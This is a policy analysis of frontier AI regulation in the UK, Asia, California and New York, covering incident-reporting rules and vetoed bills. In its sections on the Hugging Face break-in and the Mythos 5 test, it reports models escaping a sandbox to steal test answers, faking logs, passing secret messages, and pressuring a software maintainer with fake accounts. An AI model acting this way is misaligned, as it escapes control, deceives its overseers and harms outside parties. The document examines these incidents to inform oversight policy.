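Labour's election manifesto in June 2024 promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". That July, the King's Speech, which announces a government's plans for new laws, made a more cautious commitment to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation".

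In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then UK technology secretary, said that a bill within a year would make AI companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. By June 2025 ministers had postponed it until the next session of Parliament, in favour of a broader bill that would also cover copyright. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 carried over a different measure, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (Osborne Clarke, *Cyber security*, 2026), which is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and power companies from cyberattacks.

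Pressure grew in the autumn after a series of AI break-ins. Members of the House of Lords asked for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, according to *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied at the Labour conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), he argued that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that its copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model.

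The copyright argument is weak. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that the minister was "overstating the position". A developer that trains on unlicensed material in Britain risks a lawsuit from the owners, but nobody has forbidden it to train, and it can avoid that risk by buying licences. Developers can also easily avoid British copyright claims by training elsewhere. Getty Images dropped the training claim from its London lawsuit against Stability AI because it had no evidence that any training had happened in the UK.

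A few days later Narayan sounded more willing to legislate. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said in a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). Then on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new frontier AI law. He also opposed a legal requirement for independent tests before release, according to Constantin (2026) in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away, according to Corbett (2026) in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*.

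In 2024 ministers were discussing what the promised bill should contain, but as of December 2026 they are arguing against having one.

### What the AI Security Institute can do

Instead of a law, Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with more than 100 technical specialists who test frontier models. It is probably the best-known body of its kind, and it recently found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours. But AISI can't make a company hand over a model, report an incident or delay a release. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ".

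Even the access seems to have been in doubt. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) said the government had spent weeks working with the laboratories and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A body with legal powers would not have needed those weeks of negotiation, at least for companies under the jurisdiction of British courts.

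In his speech at Imperial, Narayan compared this approach to the factory inspectorate of 1833. He said earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state could not enforce them, and that Britain began to fix this with just four inspectors. This is a good argument for hiring experts, but the 1833 Act also let inspectors enter a mill without the owner's permission, and AISI has no such power. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) quotes the minister's message to developers who cannot control a model's risks, "do not release the system", but they are free to ignore it.

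The committee of MPs lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory access to models, controls on training and internal use, mandatory incident reports and a power to halt deployment. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had complained in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that existing law "does not target those who actually create and shape the systems". That law lets large developers pass liability on to the smaller companies that use their models.

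### Would a law cost Britain its access?

Reynolds mainly worries that American companies would respond to a British law by withholding their best models. Officials also fear that a new regulator could cause AISI to lose its early access, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. The worry is serious because Britain has no general-purpose frontier developer of its own.

The best available figures suggest that regulation has a modest effect on model releases. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion piece against regulation, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Smith treats this as evidence that regulation causes delays. But the EU's rate is just four percentage points higher than the UK's, although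 only the EU has a binding law on frontier models. Most of the British delays must have some other cause, such as data protection law or commercial priorities. The figures also don't show what would happen if Britain demanded access before release, the step Reynolds opposes.

Britain can also lose access without passing anything, as it did in June 2026 when Washington's order led Anthropic to disable two models.

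Reynolds has a stronger case when he says that no single country can control the race between the US and China. A British law couldn't stop a training run in Texas, but it could set conditions for selling the resulting model in Britain, as the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, argues. The EU already does this for a larger market.

The government may be about to take some of these powers anyway. On 19 October it tabled an amendment on AI to the cyber bill, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith reads the clause as letting ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. The bill could cover developers indirectly, as "critical suppliers" to, for example, a power company that uses their model or builds on one with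 open weights.

Smith is a critic and may be describing the clause at its widest. If Smith's reading is right, ministers asked for a power to order tests seven weeks before Reynolds called compulsory testing counter-productive. The two positions can just about be reconciled, because a power that ministers may use against one supplier is different from a duty on every developer. Either way, the clause would be triggered by an essential service's dependence on a model, so it would be poorly suited to supervising a model that its developer has never sold.

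### South Korea: a threshold that may catch nobody

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024, took effect on 22 January 2026. Most of it concerns support for industry, labels on AI-generated content and "high-impact" uses such as medical care and hiring. Article 32 is aimed at frontier models. It requires the operator of a system above a compute threshold to identify, assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its life cycle, set up a process to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry.

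The act left the threshold to a presidential decree, which set it at 10^26 FLOP, the same as California's. Under the decree, a system must also use the most advanced technology of its time, and its risks must be able to broadly and seriously affect people's lives, safety or fundamental rights. When the law took effect, the ministry said that no model in the world yet met all three conditions, although Epoch AI had dated the first model above 10^26 FLOP to almost a year earlier. The second and third conditions are matters of judgement, so a developer can't tell from its compute budget alone whether it is covered.

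The penalties are small. If a company breaks Article 32, the ministry can investigate and order it to stop or correct the breach. Only a company that disobeys the order risks a fine, of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), which is about a fiftieth of California's maximum for a single violation. The government has also promised that, for at least the first year, it will impose no fines and will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths.

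South Korea's law applies to foreign companies whose conduct affects Korean users, and the largest must appoint a representative in the country. The government's power to order a company to stop is stronger than any power in the American state laws. For a company with billions in revenue, losing the Korean market would matter far more than the fine.

### Japan: duties without penalties

Japan's AI Promotion Act, passed in May 2025, sets up a headquarters under the prime minister to write a national AI plan. Companies must cooperate with the government's measures, but the act sets no penalty for refusing. The government can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give the companies involved guidance or advice. The act has no compute threshold, no required tests and no fines.

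The government chose this design because it thought Japan's larger problem was too little AI. In a survey for its 2024 white paper on communications, about 9% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 46% in the United States. Officials also argued that existing laws, such as the criminal code and the copyright act, already covered most harms, and that the government should add new rules only where voluntary efforts failed.

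That reasoning works better for fraud or defamation than for a model that escapes its developer's control, because existing law mostly applies after someone has been hurt. Still, officials can embarrass a company by investigating it and publishing their findings, and Japanese firms often follow official guidance they could legally ignore.

### China: a check before the public gets in

China has had a binding control on release since August 2023, well before California or the EU. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, a company must complete a security assessment and a filing before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most chatbots. The steps are roughly these:

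1. The company checks its training data and tests the model against a national standard. The standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk.
2. Staff sample at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The company also tests whether the model refuses questions that it should refuse, and answers harmless ones.
3. The company sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which can test the model itself.
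4. The national regulator reviews the filing and adds the service to a public list.

Officials call this a filing, but it works much like a permit because a company can't lawfully launch the service until it has completed the filing. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed it.

The tests are mostly about speech. The 31 risks fall into five groups, which include political content, discrimination and violations of personal rights. None of the risks involves a model copying itself or deceiving its developer, and a company could pass with a model that is very good at hacking into power stations.

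China has started to address frontier risks, though so far in less binding language. An amendment to its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, added AI to that law for the first time. It commits the state to improve ethical rules and strengthen the monitoring and assessment of AI risks, but it doesn't specify which tests developers must run. The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which is guidance rather than law, is more detailed and discusses loss of control and help with biological or nuclear weapons.

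China's State Council, or cabinet, listed a draft of a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. The legislature's 2025 plan included AI only as a subject for further study. Instead of a general law, China has added narrow rules one at a time, which are quicker to write and easier to change.

### International texts

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is the only one of the main international texts written as a binding treaty on AI and human rights. The EU and more than a dozen countries, including the UK, the US and Japan, have signed it. It enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. None had ratified it by the end of 2025.

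Even once in force, the convention would do little about frontier training. It binds governments, which may choose how to deal with private companies, and it exempts national security. It also excludes research on systems that aren't yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The strongest clause requires each government to consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, so a government could decide against a ban and still comply.

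The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 has far more supporters, but it has no legal force and sets no limit on AI training. The G20, a forum of large economies, can't make law either, so the Carolina Principles its ministers agreed to in September 2026 don't bind any developer. The US Commerce Department's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), issued in North Carolina that month, is a pledge to train workers "on a voluntary basis", with a blank space for the name of whoever makes it.

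Other international bodies have many members but little power. All 193 UN member states attended the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The co-chairs of the UN's scientific panel made no policy recommendations there, to avoid politicising their evidence. Later that month, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which Chinese officials describe as a platform for cooperation on innovation. The US issued its own statement on AI opportunity with 34 partners. Britain wants to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to develop a "new global code", so any agreement is at least a year away.

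### Training, internal use and public services

| Measure | Legal status | Training | Internal use | Public services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK testing by AISI | Voluntary | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force, with fines on hold for at least a year | Yes, for systems the developer goes on to provide | Probably not | Yes |
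| Japan's AI Promotion Act | In force, without penalties | No specific duty | No specific duty | No specific duty |
| China's Interim Measures | In force | Only the training data and methods of public services | No | Yes |
| Council of Europe convention | Signed, but without ratifications at the end of 2025 | Mostly excluded | Each government decides | Each government decides |
| New Delhi and G20 texts | Not binding | No limit | No limit | No limit |

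South Korea's act comes closest to supervising training, because its duties cover a system's whole life cycle. But it defines an AI developer as someone who develops and provides AI, which seems to leave out a company that keeps its model to itself. China's measures on generative AI expressly exempt organisations that develop or use it without offering it to the public. Separate Chinese rules require an ethics review for some AI research, including work on highly autonomous systems that could endanger safety or health, so a committee might still have to review a secret project.

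If a company trained the 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP model in South Korea, the UK or Japan and let only its own engineers use it, it would probably not have to tell any of those governments about the model's risks. A large developer in California would have to tell the state.

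## Do the laws change what developers do?

So far the laws have changed developers' documents more visibly than their conduct, though most of the companies SB 53 covers were writing safety frameworks before it passed. By early December 2026, nobody had publicly reported a fine under SB 53 or the EU's rules on frontier models, but SB 53 had been in force for only 11 months. California officials decided that the year's best-known AI break-in did not need to be reported to them.

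### What happened to the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues found 12 developers with frameworks in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, also counted 12 the following September. The law therefore doesn't seem to have led more companies to adopt frameworks, perhaps because few large ones were left without one.

At least six of the 12 issued new versions in 2026: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI. Zhu compared successive versions, using Claude models for much of the coding, and traced 710 commitments across 12 revisions. Zhu counted a change as material if, for example, it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold or how strongly it bound the company. For eight of the revisions, the company had also published its own account of the changes, such as a changelog or blog post. Zhu checked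 whether someone who read only that account would learn of each change.

Those eight revisions contained 392 material changes. In their accounts of the revisions, the companies clearly identified 36% of these changes, partly identified 34%, and left out 30%. Across all 12 revisions, three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies clearly announced 30% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 48% of those that strengthened one. Google DeepMind, for example, dropped the figure "2x" from its threshold for AI that accelerates research, while announcing that it had sharpened its capability levels.

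SB 53 requires large developers to publish a justification when they materially change a framework, but Zhu found no sign that companies became more open about changes in 2026. Companies failed to clearly identify 60% of material changes in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five after it. Zhu acknowledges that eight revisions are far too few to show that the law made no difference. The coding is also uncertain on this point, because two other Claude models often disagreed with Zhu about whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change, and no second person checked. A company can explain why it changed a framework without listing what changed, so Zhu proposes requiring that list.

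xAI published no account at all of its June 2026 revision, in which Zhu counted 44 material changes. If xAI is a large developer under SB 53 and did not publish a justification somewhere else, this may be a breach. Zhu doesn't allege one, and the statute doesn't define a "material modification".

The effect of California's SB 53 is clearest at Anthropic, which now has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its older Responsible Scaling Policy. The framework's first version dates from December 2025, the month before SB 53 took effect, and its clause on updates follows the statute almost word for word. Anthropic also moved its commitments on security audits from the old policy into the framework, without mentioning the move in its account of the revision. The move made those commitments harder to find, but also more binding if California can enforce only the framework. Anthropic has since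 withdrawn the framework's first three versions, so outsiders can't check its changelog against them.

No published study appears to score the frameworks against SB 53's ten required subjects, but some of Stelling and colleagues' criteria overlap with the law. On transparency about test results, scores ranged from 0% to 77%, with Anthropic highest, OpenAI and Microsoft at 64% and Google DeepMind at 43%. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes an automated system in which several language models score the public documentation of AI models, partly against Annex IV of the EU AI Act, which lists the documentation required for high-risk systems such as hiring software. The documentation duties for frontier models are in a different annex, so a high score would not show that a frontier developer complies.

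### Allegations, subpoenas and a lawsuit

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model as a "high" cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. Its framework called for safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research, and the Midas Project said OpenAI had not put them in place.

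OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not do. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and ten months later no public ruling has settled the dispute. Only the attorney general can go to court to enforce SB 53's penalties, as the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) notes.

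A company that writes a vague framework can defend itself by pointing to the ambiguity. But the Midas Project could make its case only because OpenAI had published both the framework and a safety report on the model. Before 2026, the same argument would have had no legal consequences in California.

California has not yet published any figures on incident reports, and its first annual summary isn't due until 2027. Legislators and the governor can receive the reports but may see redacted versions, according to CalMatters (2025). At a hearing on 10 August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

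Officials have used older laws more forcefully. In early August the attorneys general of 15 states, none of which has a frontier AI law in force, wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in. They suggested that OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and privacy laws, told it to preserve its records, and asked it to stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could do so safely (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation that month and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

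On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco, as Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. One likely reason is that these laws offer more than fines. A court can order a company to stop a nuisance, whereas SB 53 gives the attorney general no express power to halt dangerous tests. The unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other statutes, so the case could still involve SB 53.

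Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses the company of refusing to give details, so it is hard to know how serious most of these cases were. If the figure is roughly right, California learned far more from a few months of subpoenas than the public has learned from SB 53.

### The Hugging Face break-in

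In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. They escaped the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to steal the test answers. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to Bonta's complaint. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

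Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), told the August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. This is clearly right for three of the law's four kinds of incident. Two require death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, and nobody has reported damage anywhere near $1 billion.

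It is less clear whether the fourth kind applies, which is deception of the developer that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In late August, after Snow testified, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. That behavior sounds a lot like deceiving the developer.

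KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives another reason why no report was due: the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. This reading seems too broad, because the law excludes only deception during a test designed to provoke it, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. The better argument for OpenAI is that the deception didn't materially raise the risk of a catastrophe, though this is debatable, since hundreds of agents took part in a real cyberattack that their developer failed to notice. Cal OES has not publicly changed its position. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every hack involving an AI company.

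If the fourth category applied, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to Cal OES. It had publicly linked its models to the attack by late July, so the report would have been due no later than early August. The deadline could have been earlier, because OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May.

SB 53 may also apply because it requires developers to follow their published frameworks, whether or not anyone was hurt. Bonta alleges that OpenAI didn't follow its internal policies on testing. If those policies were part of its published framework, not following them would violate the law even if the break-in wasn't reportable.

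New York and Illinois could not have required a report, because their laws don't take effect until January 2027. Those laws list the same four kinds of incident, so OpenAI could make the same argument under them.

The EU is the jurisdiction most likely to have required OpenAI to report the incident. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, so running the test internally should not exempt it, but the unreleased model's status is less certain. The report would have been due to the AI Office before the end of July. No public information shows whether OpenAI sent one, and the European Commission could not enforce the duty until 2 August.

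### The Mythos 5 test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident that month while testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic called this conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI reported that October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), that no harm resulted. It also replayed the scenario and found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not make an attack less likely.

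The incident probably wasn't reportable in California, because nobody was hurt and the model deceived a stranger rather than Anthropic, its developer. SB 53's fourth category of reportable incident covers only deception of the developer. The New York and Illinois definitions have the same gap.

AISI ran the test and knew the most about it, but had no duty to tell any of these regulators. Any duty to report would have fallen on Anthropic. A developer might therefore learn of an incident late, and its reporting deadline in California would start only when it found out.

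The EU code would require a report only if the failed attack counted as a "serious cybersecurity breach" and Anthropic was supplying Mythos 5 in the EU. The natural reading of "breach" is that someone got in, and AISI's account suggests that the attack did no damage. A cautious company might report the episode anyway, since the code asks signatories to track serious risks and a regulator would want to know about it.

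| Law | Status in July 2026 | Hugging Face break-in | Mythos 5 test | Who would report, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Not reportable, according to the state; arguable because of the faked logs | Probably not reportable | The developer, within 15 days |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Not yet in effect | Same definition as California | Same definition as California | The developer, within 72 hours |
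| SB 315 (Illinois) | Not yet in effect | Same definition as California | Same definition as California | The developer, within 72 hours, to two agencies |
| EU AI Act and code | Duties applied, but the Commission could not yet enforce them | Probably reportable, at least for GPT-5.6 Sol | Doubtful | The developer, within five days for a serious breach |

In both cases, the public learned what happened because the organisations chose to disclose it. Airlines and regulators have long treated near misses as some of the most useful safety evidence because these incidents reveal faults before anyone is killed. The American definitions leave out most near misses. OpenAI asked California in August to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

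### Checking claims the state can't test

*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others, is mostly a guide to making SB 53 work. One of its writers has since joined Cal OES and another has joined Anthropic. The report defends the law as a way to gather evidence, because acting too early could lock in bad rules and acting too late could leave people unprotected. It also identifies several choices that California must make early, and the events of 2026 help with each of them.

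California has no register of the large frontier developers its law covers, so it largely depends on companies to recognise that the law applies to them. This helps explain Bauer-Kahan's uncertainty about compliance, since it is hard to notice a missing report without a list of who should have sent one. New York and Illinois will have such lists from January 2027, and California could consult them.

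Another question is how much detail a framework needs. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about whether a safeguard applied to all high-risk models or only to autonomous ones. California could prevent arguments like this by asking each developer to state exactly what triggers each safeguard and who decides whether it applies, without writing a technical standard itself.

California must also sort the reports it receives. Developers and the public send them through the same portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, so officials could receive both a chatbot user's worries and a company's report that it has lost control of a model. They could rank reports by what they reveal about a developer's control of its models, and not only by the damage so far. The Hugging Face break-in would then rank near the top even though nobody was hurt. But officials may not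 learn of incidents that nobody has to report, and Ziosi and colleagues want California to make sure it gets enough information about serious ones.

Verification is the hardest of these tasks. A state office can read a framework, but it would struggle to repeat a developer's tests on a model it can't run. The Carnegie writers want California to strengthen the outside organisations that evaluate models. METR and Redwood's outside investigation of OpenAI's agents uncovered the faked logs, but OpenAI restricted it to events between 26 June and 13 July, and the researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Companies can impose limits like these because outside access is voluntary. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 frameworks they studied included a commitment to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression.

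Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had predicted much of this in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*. The group objects that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and so depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It adds that a developer that discovers a catastrophic risk in a model already on sale has no duty under SB 53 to reduce it, except as its own framework promises.

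Events in 2026 mostly support the group's view. A watchdog made the public allegations about frameworks, the victim discovered the main break-in, and the state got its most striking figure by subpoena. The Carnegie writers could fairly reply that SB 53 was meant as a first step, and that the confidential reports may be more useful than outsiders can tell. But officials could not tell the legislature whether companies were complying, which weakens that defence.

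### Law or habit?

OpenAI made its largest known change in conduct after the break-in. It paused reinforcement learning, a type of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and in August it was still holding back its largest planned run, according to The Next Web. No statute required this. Fear of lawsuits, embarrassment and concern about the models may have contributed, but the reporting requirements in SB 53 probably did not.

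The largest developers were already doing most of what SB 53 requires, so a published framework or safety report is weak evidence of the law's effect. Anthropic's compliance framework is better evidence because its timing and wording match the statute. But it shows only a change in paperwork, and Anthropic might have taken the same precautions without the law.

A better test would be to repeat Stelling and colleagues' scoring in 2027 with the same criteria. If SB 53 works, scores should rise more on the subjects it covers than on others, and more at large developers than at companies below its thresholds. New York's law allows another comparison because it requires more detail from January 2027. If companies rewrite vague passages around that date, New York's law is the most likely cause.

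The most useful evidence is inside the companies. Bonta's lawsuit may reveal whether anyone at OpenAI delayed a test, tightened security or rewrote a promise because of SB 53. California could also publish the number of developers that send their quarterly summaries on internal use, without disclosing the contents. Developers did not generally send the state such summaries before 2026, so a change in this practice would be the easiest to attribute to the law.

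## Why do proposals stall or shrink before they become law?

The first frontier AI bills that the California and New York legislatures passed would probably have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. But Governor Newsom vetoed California's bill, and Governor Hochul signed New York's only after legislators had agreed to replace most of it. Congress has not passed a bill on frontier developers.

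### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Assembly passed it 48 to 16 on 28 August and the Senate passed it 30 to 9 the next day, according to a wiki article on the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) with the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*.

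| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Models above 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties only for developers with over $500 million in revenue | Different test |
| Safety protocol | In place before training, and specific enough for an outsider to check | A published framework, with no minimum level of detail | Weakened |
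| Shutdown | Developer must be able to halt training and every copy it controls | None | Dropped |
| Models with an unreasonable risk | No release, and no use beyond training, testing and legal compliance | No ban | Dropped |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None | Dropped |
| Incident report | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, for a much shorter list of events | Weakened |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | Lower, but easier to trigger |
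| Damages and court orders | Attorney general can seek both | No express power | Dropped |
| Whistleblowers | All employees, plus contractors who work on severe risks | Staff who deal with critical safety incidents | Weakened |
| Cloud companies | Must identify customers who could train a covered model | None | Dropped |
| New regulator | Nine-member Board of Frontier Models | None | Dropped |
| Plan for a public computing cluster | Yes | Yes | Kept |
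| Public report on each new model | None | Yes | Added |
| Regular summaries of risks from internal use | None | Yes | Added |

The most important provision of SB 1047 missing from SB 53 is a general duty to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Under SB 1047, a court could have found a developer at fault even if the developer had followed its own safety protocol perfectly. SB 53 requires no safety measures beyond those in the developer's own framework, even if that framework is weak.

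Liability shrank along with that duty. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general, but not victims, sue for damages under the act, and it would have voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability to customers.

Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $200 million on computing power to train a model would have faced a maximum fine of $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. These fines would have applied only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53 limits the fine to $1 million, but a court can impose it for a missing document, before anyone suffers harm.

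SB 1047 also defined incidents more broadly. Developers would have had to report stolen weights, a critical failure of their controls, or a model acting without a user's request, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI would have struggled to argue that the Hugging Face break-in fell outside this definition.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

Many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, fought the bill, as Gluck reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024). Nancy Pelosi, the San Francisco congresswoman, criticised it as a threat to innovation. Elon Musk supported it, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024), although it would probably have applied to his company, xAI.

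Newsom did not dispute the danger. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, wrote that the state could not afford to wait for a catastrophe before acting. He had three objections to the bill:

- By covering only the largest models, it could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.
- It ignored how people use a system, such as whether it makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data.
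- It did not rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do.

Governor Newsom's objections to SB 1047 about model size, use and adaptability can't explain why he vetoed it but signed SB 53. SB 53 kept the compute threshold, added a revenue test and doesn't distinguish between uses either. SB 1047 would also have been easier to adapt, because a state agency would have updated its compute threshold every year.

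The objection about evidence explains more, since SB 53 is largely a way to collect evidence. The cost to industry probably mattered too. Newsom begins his veto message by boasting that California has 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His office's announcement that he had signed SB 53, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), praised the law's "commonsense guardrails" and promised that innovation would continue.

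The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mostly just required companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. That describes SB 53 better than SB 1047, which also included a ban on unreasonable risks, a shutdown requirement and audits. Companies had good reason to see these as a bigger burden.

The legislature passed both SB 1047 and SB 53, but the governor vetoed SB 1047. The Senate approved the final text of SB 53 by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, almost the same margin as for SB 1047. Overriding the veto would have taken 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than SB 1047 had received. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists the veto as the last action, still awaiting consideration in the Senate.

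### How the RAISE Act shrank twice

New York's bill lost its audits and whistleblower protections before the legislature passed it, and its ban on unreasonable risks afterwards. The table's middle column shows the version legislators passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). The columns on either side show the Senate's original bill and its replacement text.

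| Clause | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on deploying a model with an unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Court orders to stop violations | Yes | Yes | No express power |
| Report of stolen weights | If the theft shows a higher risk of critical harm | Same | Only if death or injury results |
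| Maximum fine | 5% of the cost of training compute, then 15% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Dedicated office and registration | No | No | Yes |
| Start date | 90 days after becoming law | Same | 1 January 2027 |

The June text counted a company's own use of a model as deployment, except for training, testing and legal compliance, so its ban would have covered some models that developers never sell. The text also covered cheaper models that a company trains on a frontier model's output, if the computing cost more than $5 million. That provision partly met Newsom's objection about small but dangerous models, but the final law leaves it out.

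New York's procedure makes it easy to rewrite a bill after it passes. Governor Hochul had until the end of the year to act on the bill and could negotiate "chapter amendments", which are changes that legislators agree to make to a bill they have already passed, according to MultiState. When she signed the bill, Hochul wrote that it imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York Law Journal (2025) reported that technology companies and others had "aggressively asserted their views" and led her to soften the bill.

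Hochul had a point about specificity, because the June text did not define how much risk was unreasonable. But the final law removed the ban instead of clarifying it, and the lower fines and later start date did not make the duties clearer. The June text would have taken effect on 19 March 2026, four months before the break-in.

Some changes strengthened the law. The June text covered harm to at least 100 people, while the final text covers harm to more than 50. The new office can also add reporting duties without new legislation, a power the June text did not give the attorney general.

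### The record in Congress

The main public trackers of AI bills don't give a separate count of those on frontier developers, so any total depends on the criteria used. A strict count would include only bills that put duties on companies because they develop frontier models, or that set up federal oversight of that work. House and Senate versions of the same bill would count as one.

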